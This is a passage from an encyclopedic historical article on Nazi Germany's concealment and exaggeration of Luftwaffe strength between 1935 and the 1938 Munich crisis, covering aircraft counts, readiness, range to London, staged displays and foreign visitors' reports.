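# Nazi Germany's exaggeration of Luftwaffe strength before the Munich crisis

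## The Luftwaffe, its rivals and the Czechoslovak crisis of 1938

Nazi Germany announced the existence of its air force, the Luftwaffe, in March 1935. Over the next three and a half years, Adolf Hitler and his air commanders exaggerated its strength and staged displays for foreign visitors to support their claims. At a conference in Munich in September 1938, Britain and France agreed to let Germany take the Sudetenland, the mainly German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. Many people in both governments feared that Germany would bomb London and Paris if war came. Historians still disagree about how much of that fear Germany had created and how much the fear influenced the decision.

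Germany's conduct was an exaggeration bluff, in which one side convinces an opponent that it is stronger than it is so that the opponent gives way without a fight. Germany had previously hidden its military flying for fifteen years.

### From a forbidden air force to an announced one

The Treaty of Versailles, which the victors of the First World War imposed on Germany in 1919, allowed the country a small army and navy but no air force. Article 198, in the text that the French Senate publishes, reads, "The armed forces of Germany must not include any military or naval air forces."

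Enforcement was weak. The Allied commission that inspected German aviation closed in 1922, after certifying that disarmament was complete. *The Semi-Secret Birth of the Luftwaffe* (Correll, 2014) describes how Germany preserved military aviation during and after the inspections. The army's commander, Hans von Seeckt, kept 180 former flying officers in an officer corps of 4,000. In 1924 the army opened a secret air base at Lipetsk in Soviet Russia, about 300 miles south-east of Moscow, and equipped it with fifty Dutch-built fighters ordered through Argentina. Airmen there received their mail through a post office box in Berlin. At home, young men learned to fly in gliding and sports clubs, which had 30,000 members by 1935, and the state airline Lufthansa worked closely with the army.

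All this did more to preserve skills than to build a force. By 1932 the hidden air arm had 550 pilots and 228 aircraft, fewer than forty of them military types. The aircraft industry was small too. The historian Williamson Murray writes in ibiblio's *The Luftwaffe* that German aircraft firms employed about 4,000 workers when Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, and that planners that summer could get barely 1,000 aircraft into their first production programme, most of them trainers. By the autumn of 1938 the workforce had passed 200,000.

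Three men ran the expansion. Hermann Göring, a fighter pilot in the First World War and the second man in the Nazi state, was air minister and then commander-in-chief. He won the new service money and independence, but in Murray's judgement knew almost nothing about running an air force. His deputy Erhard Milch, who had been head of Lufthansa, did most of the organising in the early years. Ernst Udet, a celebrated wartime fighter pilot and later a stunt flyer, took charge of aircraft development, though he had no engineering training.

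Germany revealed its air force in stages, so accounts differ on the date. On 9 March 1935 foreign air attachés in Berlin learned that the force had officially existed since 1 March, according to the chronology *Events Leading Up to World War II*, reproduced by ibiblio. The news that reached London, according to the Taranaki Daily News' *German Air Force* (1935), was that the force's chosen officers would wear uniform and hold rank from 1 April. The prosecution at Nuremberg later dated Göring's announcement to 10 March, according to a transcript from the Nuremberg Trials Project. The American chargé d'affaires in London, Atherton (1935), cabled home a British Foreign Office view that it came on Monday the 11th. On 16 March Hitler also brought back conscription, another breach of the treaty.

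The Wanganui Chronicle (1935) reported Göring's assurance that the new air force would be strong enough to defend Germany against air attack and would never threaten the peace of other nations. Later that month, however, Hitler told the British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, that Germany had already reached air parity with Britain. Hansard (1935), the official record of parliamentary debates, shows that Simon confirmed Hitler had said this. Air parity meant equality in first-line aircraft, and the British public and Parliament judged their governments by it in these years.

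### Hiding strength and inflating it

Germany concealed its existing air power until March 1935 and afterwards claimed air power that it lacked. Concealment tends to lower foreign estimates of military strength, while exaggeration tends to raise them, and the two kinds of deception serve opposite needs.

A weak country that has begun to rearm in breach of a treaty has reason to fear that its neighbours will attack before it is ready. Soon after taking office, Hitler told his generals that if France had any statesmen, it would go to war in the immediate future. Germany concealed its rearmament to get through this period of weakness. This may have been less necessary than it seemed, since the Foreign Office officials whom Atherton quoted believed Hitler had only just realised that Germany could have rearmed at any time in the previous twelve years without provoking a preventive war.

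Exaggeration is useful later, when a government wants concessions without fighting. Unlike concealment, it requires letting foreigners see a few chosen things and guess at the rest. Stanley Baldwin, a leading figure in the British government, described the effect in a Commons debate in May 1935, the month before he became prime minister. In Hansard's *Defence Policy* (1935), he said that an authoritarian state could rearm in secret, with nothing in the press or parliament, and that Germany had now partly lifted the veil. He added that lifting it only partly was "quite as dangerous" as leaving it down, and perhaps worse, because people fill in what they cannot see with rumour.

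In 1935 Germany shifted only partly from concealment to exaggeration. It began to overstate the size and readiness of its air force but went on hiding its military spending. The military budget it published for 1936 came to about 340 million reichsmarks, while actual spending exceeded three billion.

### Four ways to count one air force

An air force's strength is easy to exaggerate because its aircraft can be counted in several accurate ways. The largest total includes every aircraft the service owns, even trainers, transports and machines in storage. First-line strength is a narrower measure. Sir Philip Sassoon, the junior air minister who presented the British air budget of 1936, complained in Hansard's *Sir Philip Sassoon's Statement* that people often misunderstood the term. He defined it as the fighting strength of the squadrons, excluding aircraft in training and experimental units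 and all reserves, even those the squadrons held. He added that the excluded aircraft largely outnumbered those counted.

On any given day, some first-line aircraft are under repair or waiting for parts. The share of a unit's aircraft that are fit to fly is called serviceability, or the "in-commission rate" in some sources. For the Luftwaffe as a whole, it was 57 per cent on 1 August 1938. Serviceable aircraft are also of little use in a war without crews who can navigate, bomb and shoot.

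An invented country, A, has 2,000 military aircraft. Of these, 700 are trainers, 200 are transports and 300 are in reserve, which leaves a first-line strength of 800. If 65 per cent of these are serviceable, 520 can fly today. If A has only 400 fully trained crews, it can send 400 aircraft to war. Its neighbour, B, has fewer aircraft but maintains them better and has trained more people.

| What is counted | Country A | Country B |
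|---|---|---|
| All aircraft | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| First-line strength | 800 | 700 |
| Serviceable first-line aircraft | 520 | 560 |
| Serviceable aircraft with a fully trained crew | 400 | 500 |

A is well ahead of B on the top line and behind on the bottom line. Without inventing any aircraft, A's propagandists can claim a lead of nearly three to one by comparing A's total with B's first-line strength.

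Real figures from the period varied in the same way. Correll counts 1,800 Luftwaffe aircraft at the start of 1935, including 370 bombers and 250 fighters. In Hansard's *Air Estimates 1935* (1935), a British minister credited France with 1,650 first-line machines, while Baldwin that May used a figure of about 1,500, which excluded French aircraft in the Far East. A government's figures for its own force also needed careful reading. Sassoon told the Commons in December 1935 (Hansard, 1935) that the Royal Air Force had an establishment, the number of aircraft its units were supposed to have, of about 1,180 first-line aircraft. He noted that some of these units were still forming and were below that number.

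Ministers knew that first-line strength was a limited measure. The 1935 air estimates speech described it as the most readily available basis for comparison but far from the only one, and Baldwin listed reserves, training and morale among the things it left out. He also admitted that it was "always difficult to know what parity is". But politicians still argued mainly about first-line figures, because they were simple and could be compared with a rival's. It was much harder for an outsider to find out how many aircraft were serviceable or how well their crews were trained.

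### The crisis, March to September 1938

On 12 March 1938 German troops entered Austria, and the next day Hitler annexed the country. German territory now enclosed the western half of Czechoslovakia on three sides. About three million German speakers lived in Czechoslovakia, most of them in the Sudetenland, which also held the country's main border fortifications. In Berlin that month, Hitler told Konrad Henlein, who led their largest party, to keep making demands that the Czechoslovak government could not accept.

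A 1925 treaty required France to aid Czechoslovakia if Germany attacked without provocation. A parliamentary question of 17 March, in Hansard (1938), referred to a French notice to the British government that France would stand by its obligations. The Soviet Union had signed a pact with Czechoslovakia in May 1935, but it had to help only if France did so first.

Britain had no such treaty. Neville Chamberlain, prime minister since May 1937, set out the British position in the Commons on 24 March. According to a newspaper report in Papers Past, he had considered promising France full support if it went to war under its treaty, or directly declaring Britain against interference with Czechoslovakia's independence, but refused to do either. He argued that both commitments would take the final decision on peace or war out of the British government's hands, in a part of Europe where Britain's vital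 interests were less involved than in France and Belgium.

The refusal was not a promise of neutrality. If France fought Germany, Britain would find it very hard to stand aside, and British ministers wanted Hitler to bear that in mind. On 27 August Simon, by then chancellor of the exchequer, reaffirmed the March policy in a speech at Lanark. Historic Hansard's *House of Representatives* (1938), which records an account of the crisis given to the Australian parliament, summarises his warning that once anyone resorted to violence, countries outside the original quarrel might be drawn in and no one could say where it would end.

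A false alarm had meanwhile made matters worse. On 19 May reports, mainly from Czechoslovak intelligence, said that German troops were massing near the border. Czechoslovakia called up reservists the next day, and Britain and France warned Germany. The alarm had passed by 23 May, and no evidence of unusual German preparations has been found. It remains uncertain who supplied the misleading reports. Hitler appeared to the outside world to have backed down, and on 30 May he signed a directive to destroy Czechoslovakia, which required the army to be ready by 1 October. The British and French governments, shaken by how near war had seemed, pressed the Czechoslovaks harder for concessions. This was appeasement, the policy of conceding to a rival's demands to avoid war.

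The last stage took less than three weeks:

- **12 September.** Hitler denounced Czechoslovakia's treatment of its Germans in a speech at Nuremberg. Riots followed in the Sudetenland, and the Czechoslovak government imposed martial law.
- **15 September.** Chamberlain flew to Germany and met Hitler at Berchtesgaden, his mountain home. Hitler demanded the Sudetenland. Over the following days the British and French governments agreed that Czechoslovakia should give up its mainly German districts, and on 21 September the Czechoslovak government accepted under heavy pressure.
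- **22 to 24 September.** Chamberlain brought this acceptance to Hitler at Godesberg, on the Rhine. Hitler said it was no longer enough. He wanted German troops to occupy the territory almost at once, with 1 October as the final date. The British cabinet and the French government rejected those terms. Czechoslovakia mobilised its army, France called up reservists, and Londoners dug trenches in the parks.
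- **28 September.** The House of Commons, which the Speaker had recalled from its summer recess, met at a quarter to three, as Hansard's *Commons Chamber* (1938) records. Chamberlain was still describing the crisis to members when word came that Hitler had invited him to a conference.
- **29 to 30 September.** Hitler, Chamberlain, the French prime minister Édouard Daladier and the Italian dictator Benito Mussolini met in Munich. In the early hours of the 30th they signed an agreement that gave Germany the Sudetenland in steps between 1 and 10 October. Czechoslovakia had no seat at the conference.

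The British and French foreign ministers also influenced the outcome. Lord Halifax had supported Chamberlain's policy but balked at the Godesberg terms. Georges Bonnet wanted above all to keep France from having to honour its treaty with Czechoslovakia.

Germany thus gained the territory and its fortifications without a battle. Attributing this to exaggeration of the Luftwaffe's strength requires evidence that Germany overstated that strength, that the overstatement shaped foreign governments' estimates, and that the estimates changed those governments' decisions. Evidence for one of these does not establish the next. British officers could have overestimated the Luftwaffe because of their own assumptions about bombing, whatever Göring told visitors. Ministers who remembered the losses of 1914 to 1918 had reasons to avoid another war that did not depend on the number of German aircraft.

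## What the Luftwaffe could do in 1938

Historians have used the Luftwaffe quartermasters' records of aircraft strength. On 1 August 1938 the Luftwaffe had 2,847 first-line aircraft, or 2,928 with transports, according to HyperWar's *Development of German Air Power, 1933–34*, which reproduces an appendix from a British official history. HyperWar's *First-line Aircraft* gives 3,307 for 30 September, the day the four leaders signed the Munich agreement.

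Most of that increase was transports. The August total included 81 of them and the September total 308, so they account for 227 of the 379 extra aircraft. Without transports, the force grew by about 5 per cent, from 2,847 to 2,999. Comparing August's 2,847 with September's 3,307 suggests that it grew by 16 per cent in two months, but most of that apparent growth comes from counting transports only in the September figure.

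Historians have disagreed over the 1939 figures for much the same reason. Martin Gilbert, Churchill's biographer, credited Germany with at least 4,300 first-line aircraft by September 1939, which would support Churchill's pre-war warnings. Overy (1984), in *German Air Strength 1933 to 1939*, put the true figure at 2,893 serviceable first-line combat aircraft. The quartermasters' totals for 2 September 1939 were 3,609 without transports and 4,161 with them. The two historians' figures differ mostly because Overy leaves out transports and aircraft under repair.

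### Too few crews, too few spares

The case that the Luftwaffe was unready rests mainly on Williamson Murray's figures for August 1938, in the history hosted by ibiblio. On 1 August, only 49 per cent of its bombers and 70 per cent of its fighters were serviceable. Across the whole force the rate was 57 per cent, so between 1,600 and 1,700 aircraft could have flown that day.

The shortage of crews was worse. Of the 1,409 bomber crews the Luftwaffe had authorised, 378 (27 per cent) were fully operational, 411 were only partly trained, and 620 did not exist. Dive-bomber units had about the same proportion of fully operational crews, 80 out of 300. Fighter units had 537 out of 938, and enough partly trained crews to fill nearly all the other places.

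These shortages would have compounded each other in the first week of a war. If the Luftwaffe had about as many bombers in August as it did in late September (1,128), then some 550 were fit to fly, but there were only 378 good crews to man them. Commanders could have left about 170 airworthy bombers on the ground, or sent them out with half-trained men and accepted the accidents. They had no spare trained crews to replace the first losses. General Albert Kesselring, a former chief of the air staff, admitted in March 1939 that he doubted whether an average crew could hit its target with any accuracy at night or in bad weather.

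Part of the trouble was that the Luftwaffe had been replacing its first generation of aircraft since 1936. Its main early bomber, the three-engined Junkers Ju 52, was so poor in that role that bomber units pressed for a replacement. The Air Ministry rushed three twin-engined bombers, the Junkers Ju 86, the Heinkel He 111 and the Dornier Do 17, into production before it had finished evaluating them. Murray judges the Ju 86 virtually useless and the He 111 the most promising. Accident rates rose and serviceability fell while units converted to the new aircraft. In a later article on the balance of forces at Munich, Murray calls the accident rate of 1937–38 horrendous even by the standards of the time.

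Any air force that re-equipped in those years had similar problems, but the shortage of spares was more particular to Germany because it followed from Göring's own decision. He refused advice to devote 20 to 30 per cent of production to spare parts, and put nearly everything into first-line strength. Murray, citing the historian Edward Homze, quotes him as saying that what counted was numbers "to impress Hitler and to enable Hitler, in turn, to impress the world". Spare engines in a depot did not raise the first-line count, and visitors and newspapers would not notice them. After the crisis the Luftwaffe's chief of supply reported that the depots held spare engines equal to only 4 or 5 per cent of those in service. Units kept some aircraft flying by stripping parts from others.

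Nor could the factories have made good heavy losses. They built 5,235 aircraft in 1938, of which 3,350 were combat types. Successive production plans had called for more:

| 1938 output | All types | Combat types |
|---|---|---|
| Plan 6 | 5,800 | 4,129 |
| Plan 7 | 6,021 | 3,971 |
| Plan 7/8 | 6,154 | 3,710 |
| Actual | 5,235 | 3,350 |

Total output was lower than the 5,606 aircraft of 1937, but factories were turning from trainers to warplanes. Combat output rose by nearly a third, to 3,350 aircraft a year, or about 280 a month. German planners in 1938 expected a war to use up half of all bombers and fighters every month, which on September's strength would have been about 950 aircraft. In June 1938 fuel storage tanks held only a quarter of what mobilisation required, about four months of full wartime consumption, and stocks of aviation lubricants were 6 per cent of the requirement.

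### The recovery by late September

The Luftwaffe was at a low point in August, but it looked much healthier by the time the crisis came to a head eight weeks later. Basil Collier's official history of British home defence prints the German returns for 26 September in its chapter *The Eve of the War*, and they differ sharply from Murray's summer figures.

| | August 1938 | 26 September 1938 |
|---|---|---|
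| Serviceable, whole force | 57% | 94% |
| Serviceable, bombers | 49% | 92% |
| Serviceable, fighters | 70% | 95% |
| Fully trained bomber crews | 378 | 744 |
| Partly trained bomber crews | 411 | 427 |

Of the Luftwaffe's 1,128 bombers, 1,040 were fit to fly, as were 738 of its 773 fighters. Murray acknowledges the recovery in a single sentence. His later article, which argues that the West's position was less dangerous in 1938 than it became in 1939, gives only the summer rate of "barely over 50 percent". Anyone who read only that article would underestimate the force Hitler had during the Godesberg talks.

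The recovery was real, but it depended on measures that weakened the Luftwaffe elsewhere. The Luftwaffe drastically cut flying and training time, which reduced wear and crashes. It gave about 60 per cent of its front-line machines an early partial overhaul, while also equipping new units and re-equipping old ones. The chief of supply later listed the consequences: first-line units had no reserve aircraft, either to replace accident losses or for mobilisation, the training schools had given up machines to the combat units, and the depots lacked engines. The 92 per cent serviceability rate would probably have fallen quickly once the bombers began flying daily and needing parts. A year later, by Overy's count and the quartermasters', about 80 per cent of first-line combat aircraft were serviceable.

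The crew figures are harder to trust. The reported number of fully trained bomber crews nearly doubled in about eight weeks, while units were flying less than usual, so ordinary training cannot explain the increase. The schools may have sent instructors to front-line units along with their aircraft, or units may have lowered their standards for passing crews as trained. The two tables may also use slightly different standards, since August's counts "fully operational" crews and September's counts "fully trained" ones. About 300 serviceable bombers still had no fully trained crew.

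Even so, several hundred modern bombers with competent crews could do great harm to a city within their reach. Some German airmen had also fought in the Spanish Civil War with the Condor Legion, an air contingent Germany sent to support Franco. By 1937 the legion was flying the He 111, the Do 17 and the new Messerschmitt Bf 109 fighter. The Germans learned in Spain how hard it was to find a target at night, and began work on radio beams to guide bombers. Murray puts them two years ahead of the RAF in this work. No other air force in western Europe had the same combination of numbers, new aircraft and recent combat experience.

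### London from German bases

Emden, in the far north-west of Germany, is about 330 miles from London, and the direct route crosses the Netherlands. The Dutch and the Belgians were neutral, so German bombers would have had to violate their airspace or fly a long way round over the North Sea, and fighters could not have escorted them.

Distance also reduced the bomb load, because a bomber can lift only so much weight from a given runway and extra fuel takes the place of bombs. Grimwood, in *Aftermath of Munich*, quotes a British Air Ministry paper written during the crisis that put the range of the He 111, the most important German bomber, at 700 miles. With that range, a direct return flight from Emden would have left about 40 miles for forming up, headwinds and finding the way home. According to the same paper, the aircraft probably could not take off from an ordinary 1,000-yard airfield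 with full tanks and more than half its bomb load of 4,400 pounds. The force best placed to attack Britain was the Second Air Fleet in north-west Germany, which had at most 279 He 111s. If all of them had taken off with half a load, they would have carried about 270 tons of bombs.

German staff officers had independently reached similar conclusions. Britain hardly figured in their plans before 1938. A staff paper of 18 February that year was the first to name British targets, including the port of London and the air bases of eastern England. In May the Luftwaffe's commanders studied the problem and decided that Germany would first have to occupy Belgium and the Netherlands to bring Britain within range of the He 111 and the Do 17. According to the British paper, the Do 17 could reach London from Germany, but performance figures for these aircraft were uncertain, and the two staffs may have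 assumed different loads. A newer bomber, the Junkers Ju 88, would have had the range, but in 1938 it existed only as a prototype. Ernst Udet had insisted that it be able to dive-bomb. That demand and some 50,000 other design changes increased its weight from 7 tons to 12, cut its speed from 500 kilometres an hour to 300, and delayed production by at least a year.

In May 1933 Robert Knauss, a Lufthansa official, proposed a fleet of 400 four-engined bombers to deter France and Poland from attacking while Germany rearmed. The German aircraft industry was then far from able to build such a fleet. Two four-engined prototypes followed, the Dornier Do 19 and the Junkers Ju 89, but the Air Ministry cancelled both in 1936.

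Many writers have blamed the cancellation on the death that year of Walther Wever, the Luftwaffe's able first chief of staff, in an air crash. Murray rejects this and argues that the bombers were cancelled because German industry had no engines powerful enough for them. In Grimwood's account, Wever's successor, Kesselring, tested the two aircraft, doubted their speed and range, and gave priority to the Ju 88. The two accounts are broadly compatible, since an underpowered bomber will be slow. A replacement, the Heinkel He 177, was under development from 1937, but its engineers never overcame its design flaws. In September 1938 the Luftwaffe had no heavy bomber in service and none close to entering service.

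On 23 August the Luftwaffe's chief of staff told General Hellmuth Felmy, who commanded the Second Air Fleet, to prepare for operations against Britain in case the Czechoslovak crisis widened. Two days later one of the fleet's staff officers suggested that an attack with current means would amount to pinpricks. On 22 September, the day Chamberlain arrived at Godesberg, Felmy wrote that with the means he had, "a war of destruction against England seemed to be excluded". His bombers lacked the range and the load, and his crews had neither the training nor the experience to fly in numbers across the sea to distant targets.

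The crew returns support Felmy's paper, which he wrote in secret for his own superiors when war was perhaps a week away. Exercises he ran in May 1939 pointed to the same conclusion, according to *Luftwaffe Air Intelligence During the Battle of Britain*. The paper should still be treated with some caution, because commanders who want more aircraft have a reason to say they have too few. Felmy ruled out a bombing campaign heavy enough to wreck Britain, which was what the British most feared. Some aircraft would probably still have got through to London, and people would have died.

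### An air force committed to the army's war

Germany planned to use even the bombers that could have reached England elsewhere. Case Green, the German plan for attacking Czechoslovakia, assigned two air fleets to the invasion. They were to destroy the Czechoslovak air force, then hinder mobilisation and the movement of reserves, then support the army's advance, and only after that attack the population. In the west the Luftwaffe's main tasks were to attack the French air force and help stop any Allied breakthrough along the Westwall, Germany's unfinished line of border fortifications.

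Because the German army was weak, planners could hardly spare bombers for raids on London. The army needed most of its divisions for Czechoslovakia and could leave only thin forces facing France and Poland. If the French had broken through in the west, bombing London would not have helped.

Historians disagree about what this shows about the Luftwaffe as an institution. Murray holds that most of its leaders, like their British and American counterparts, believed that bombing the enemy's homeland was their chief mission, but that geography and economics hindered them. Jakšić (2026), in *Operativer Luftkrieg*, argues that German airmen designed the force to win wars together with the army, striking behind the front and deep in the enemy's rear. In her view, critics who fault it for having no heavy bomber are judging it by other countries' ideas. She adds that its 1935 doctrine listed so many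 kinds of target, and gave so little practical guidance, that bomber units worked out a usable method only in the campaigns of 1940 and 1941.

The dispute over whether German officers regretted lacking a strategic bomber force or had never much wanted one matters less for September 1938, because they didn't have one and their orders were directed against Czechoslovakia. Jakšić's argument is still a useful reminder that an air force unfit to destroy London could be very good at helping an army overrun a neighbouring country.

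### The British and French air forces at the same date

On 30 September 1938, Germany led Britain in first-line aircraft by about 1.7 to 1, measured by establishment, the number that units were meant to have. Collier's table puts the German establishment at 3,346, excluding transports. The British establishment was 1,982, including squadrons overseas, so Germany's lead over the squadrons based in Britain was larger. The usual comparison is less fair because it sets the British establishment against the 3,307 aircraft that German units actually held, including transports.

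The RAF was further behind in quality than the ratio suggests. Fighter Command could mobilise 29 squadrons. Five had the modern Hurricane, whose guns did not yet work above 15,000 feet. Five more flew Gladiators, biplanes that could catch a bomber but not match a modern fighter, and the other nineteen had obsolete or obsolescent types. Collier treats twelve aircraft as the most a squadron would normally send into action together, which gives a total of 348 fighters, including 60 Hurricanes. The Spitfire had reached its first squadron in August, according to the RAF Museum's *British Military Aviation in 1938*, but none of the 29 squadrons flew it.

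Britain's other air defences were in a similar state. Radar partly covered the coast from the Wash to Dungeness, roughly from Norfolk round to Kent. London had 142 of its intended 450 barrage balloons. About a third of the planned anti-aircraft guns and searchlights were available, and some of those did not work or had the wrong ammunition. The RAF had no stored reserves of fighters. Crossland's *Britain's Air Defences and the Munich Crisis* quotes the Air Ministry's report on the crisis, which found that every RAF command was "at a transitional stage of expansion" and that preparedness was not high.

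Both air forces were partway through re-equipping and short of reserves, but the Luftwaffe was much larger and about a year further along. Britain's distance from German airfields offset much of this advantage, since weak defences matter less against bombers that arrive in small numbers, half loaded and without escort.

France had no such protection. As late as April 1936, the Luftwaffe staff had concluded from a war game that the German air force was inferior to the French, but by 1938 it was superior. Murray estimates that, after years of very small investment, French aircraft development was two years behind Germany's and a year behind Britain's. France did not switch to modern types until 1940. Germany's 2,999 combat aircraft also far outnumbered the 1,650 first-line machines with which a British minister had credited France in 1935. Most German air officers thought their twin-engined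 bombers quite adequate for attacking Paris.

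## How Germany exaggerated its air power: claims, displays and guided tours

In May 1933, when Germany had no real bombers, Robert Knauss of Lufthansa sent Erhard Milch at the German Air Ministry a study that proposed using a bomber fleet to deter other countries. Knauss took the regime's purpose to be the "restoration of Germany's great power position in Europe". He expected Poland and particularly France to resist, and intended the 400 bombers he proposed to make both countries think hard before starting a war.

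In his history on ibiblio, Murray finds two older theories in the memorandum. One came from Giulio Douhet, an Italian general who had argued that bombers would decide future wars by attacking cities and factories. The other was the "risk theory" of Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who built up the German navy before 1914. Tirpitz had reasoned that Germany needed only a fleet strong enough that Britain would lose too many ships in destroying it. Knauss applied this reasoning to air power. He thought a bomber fleet would change the European balance more than new army divisions or warships could. He also assumed that a dictatorship would hold together under bombing better than the divided societies of Britain and France.

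Colonel Konrad Gossler, who headed the army's operations section, pointed out that either side's air force could fly over the front and bomb the other's homeland. Threatening Paris would therefore also put Berlin at risk, and it would deter France only if the French expected to suffer more than the Germans. Gossler added that people had always expected new weapons to make the old ones useless, and had always been wrong. He also complained that such a fleet "might destroy war by making it impossible for both sides", which he thought would lead to pacifism.

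Knauss wanted a real fleet, which German industry could not build. But a deterrent depends on what the other side believes, and influencing beliefs costs much less than building 400 heavy bombers. George Messersmith, the American consul general in Berlin in 1933, recalled in an affidavit that Göring and Milch had spoken of air power as the "weapon of terror" that Germany could develop fastest. The prosecution read the affidavit out at Nuremberg (PHDN 1945). Messersmith was recalling twelve-year-old conversations for a prosecution, so hindsight may have sharpened the wording. His account fits Göring's own remark that numbers served to impress Hitler and let Hitler impress the world. That remark put Hitler first among the people to be impressed, which complicates any account in which he knowingly directed the whole bluff.

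Murray judges that the Luftwaffe was neither notably successful nor unsuccessful at deterring an early French or Polish attack. Hitler's 1934 non-aggression pact with Poland did more to improve Germany's position. At first, Britain reacted far more strongly to the air threat than France did. Hitler did not seriously consider Britain a possible opponent until 1937 or 1938, but he found British alarm useful in diplomacy.

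German airmen did not adopt Knauss's plan as their doctrine. *Airpower in 20th Century* reports that when the Air War Academy opened at Gatow on 1 November 1935, Walther Wever gave priority to fighting the enemy's forces alongside the German army and navy. A German translation of Douhet's book had come out that June, soon after Germany revealed its air force. The same history argues that the timing was too neat to be a coincidence, given how efficiently Joseph Goebbels ran German propaganda. This is an inference from dates, and the translation's foreword is some evidence against it, because the staff officer who wrote it praised Douhet's importance but added that "we are not committed to it". Knauss later ran the academy, where nearly all the lectures on air power concerned strategic bombing.

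### The parity claim of March 1935

Sir John Simon and Anthony Eden had planned to visit Hitler in early March 1935. The British government then published a white paper critical of German rearmament, and Hitler postponed the visit, saying he had a cold. By the time he received them, on 25 and 26 March, Germany had announced both its air force and conscription.

Hitler's claim about air strength became public on 3 April, when Sir Charles Cayzer asked Simon in the Commons whether Hitler had given any indication of the size of the German air force. Simon replied that Hitler had stated "in general terms" that Germany had reached parity with Britain (Hansard, 1935). When another member asked about conflicting statements from the German embassy in London, which the BBC had contradicted, Simon declined to add anything. He gave no number of aircraft and did not say which ones Hitler had counted.

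Whether the claim was true depends heavily on what Hitler meant. Correll counts 1,800 German aircraft at the start of 1935, but only 620 of them were bombers and fighters. The RAF's first-line establishment was about 1,180 that December. Even if reconnaissance aircraft added a few hundred to the German total, Germany was well short of parity in first-line strength. It could claim a comfortable lead by comparing all its aircraft with Britain's first-line aircraft. Counting only the RAF squadrons based in Britain would also have flattered Germany. The real gap in March was probably smaller than these numbers suggest, because the British figure is about eleven months later than the German one and includes units that were still forming.

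The poor quality of Germany's aircraft further weakened the claim. Many of its bombers were Ju 52s, which were unsatisfactory, and Murray writes that the combat aircraft in Germany's first production programme hardly deserved the name.

Two years earlier, in 1933, the same government had tried to make Germany look weak. It falsely announced that foreign bombers had flown over Berlin and dropped leaflets, and the Foreign Ministry hinted that they were Soviet. Hitler used the story to argue that Germany was defenceless among better-armed neighbours, which helped to justify rearmament. By March 1935 he no longer wanted to look defenceless. He also knew which comparison would worry the British, because they had been debating it in public. In *German Strategic Deception in the 1930s*, a 1980 RAND Corporation study, Michael Mihalka argued that the British had expressed their fears in public so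 often that Berlin could see how vulnerable they were to this kind of deception. The British government had staked its reputation on parity, and Baldwin had to answer for it in the Commons within weeks.

### Flypasts, racing aircraft and prototypes

Germany first displayed its air force publicly on 19 March 1935, ten days after foreign attachés had learned that it existed. A fighter wing named after Manfred von Richthofen, Germany's leading ace of the First World War, flew over Berlin during a blackout and air defence exercise, where the public, foreign correspondents and attachés could see it.

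The Luftwaffe then staged large flypasts. It repainted Ju 52 transports to look like newly built aircraft with bomb bays, and flew them in mass formations with Heinkel He 51 and Arado Ar 65 fighters. Barton Whaley, an American scholar of deception, wrote in *Covert German Rearmament, 1919–1939* (1984) that these fighters did not yet have suitable weapons. Spectators on the ground could not tell whether a bomber had bomb racks or a fighter had working guns.

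German bomber units did fly the Ju 52, so a formation of them in 1935 could have included both real, if poor, bombers and transports presented as bombers. An observer who reported them all as bombers would have been partly right about their role but would have greatly overestimated what they could do.

Germany exaggerated the performance of the Dornier Do 17, a twin-engined bomber. At an international meeting in Zurich in July 1937, a Do 17 outpaced several foreign fighters. The manufacturer had built that aircraft by hand, and the mass-produced Do 17s had smaller engines and were considerably slower. Foreign air officers who took the Zurich aircraft for the standard model would have concluded that their fighters could not catch German bombers.

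Germany also pursued speed records. In November 1937 a Messerschmitt Bf 109 with a boosted engine set a world record for landplanes of about 611 kilometres an hour, much faster than the fighters in the squadrons. In June 1938 Ernst Udet set a record over a 100-kilometre course in an experimental Heinkel He 100. Germany announced the aircraft as the "He 112 U", implying that it was a version of an existing fighter. Many countries built special machines for records and races, and experts knew not to judge squadron aircraft by them. The false name is harder to excuse, because it encouraged people to judge an existing fighter by the speed of an experimental aircraft.

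Germany also continued to conceal military aircraft. The Heinkel He 111 entered service with Lufthansa as a ten-seat airliner, with a smoking lounge in the space intended for a bomb bay. A foreign visitor who took both aircraft at face value would have overrated the Do 17 and missed the military purpose of the He 111, which turned out to be the better bomber.

### Tours for foreign airmen

Professional visitors were harder to mislead than a crowd because they could ask questions and look inside the aircraft, but they were also more useful to Germany if they went home impressed. Two RAF officers toured Germany in October 1936, and the historian Vincent Orange published an article about their report seventy years later. The article's title, given in Shearer's *Truman Smith's Reports on Nazi Militarism* (2014), quotes a judgement that the German air force was already "The Most Powerful in Europe".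 In April 1936, the Luftwaffe staff's war game had found the force inferior to the French air force.

The RAF and the Luftwaffe exchanged official visits in 1937. RAF officers went to Germany in January, and Milch and Udet came to Britain in October. Each side wanted to study the other, and the British had as much reason as the Germans to show their best units. The hosts chose the units, factories and aircraft that their guests saw, and guests who toured good squadrons learned little about the average one. General Joseph Vuillemin, the head of the French air force, made a similar tour of Germany in August 1938.

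The American aviator Charles Lindbergh became the visitor most closely associated with the German air force. He had become world famous in 1927 by flying alone from New York to Paris. He and his wife Anne moved to England in December 1935, after the kidnapping and murder of their first son and years of harassment by the press.

The plan to bring Lindbergh to Germany came from Major Truman Smith, the US military attaché in Berlin from 1935. Smith had to report on the German air force as well as the army, but he was an infantry officer and by his own account knew very little about aviation. Shearer, who plainly admires Smith, writes in an undergraduate thesis that Smith also had no money for espionage, too little for travel, and superiors who took little interest in attachés. Smith thought of using Lindbergh in the summer of 1936. According to *The Cloud Over Lindbergh* in Air & Space Forces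 Magazine, he guessed accurately that the Germans would show off for such a guest.

Lindbergh inspected new aircraft in development and in production, and flew several. Sources differ on how often he visited Germany. The magazine says he went six times between 1936 and 1938 but also calls October 1938 his third trip, while a news report reproduced in Econlib's *Charlie we never knew you* gives four visits before the war. The main tours were in the summer of 1936, October 1937 and October 1938, and the higher counts presumably include shorter stops.

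Lindbergh's travels got little publicity inside Germany, at his own request. TIME's *Foreign News* reported that on one visit Hitler stopped German newspapers from mentioning Lindbergh's arrival. The lack of coverage suggests that the government wanted more from his visits than domestic propaganda. It lost little by keeping them quiet, since Lindbergh could still share his impressions with foreign officials.

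### What Lindbergh and Smith reported

On 1 November 1937, soon after the second main tour, Smith sent Washington a "General Air Estimate" he had prepared with Lindbergh's help. It described Germany as once more a world power in the air, though one that would need about three more years to mature. General George Marshall, later the army's chief of staff, sent the estimate to President Franklin Roosevelt as an example of outstanding intelligence work. The financier Bernard Baruch, who advised Roosevelt, used Smith's reports when he pressed for more military preparation.

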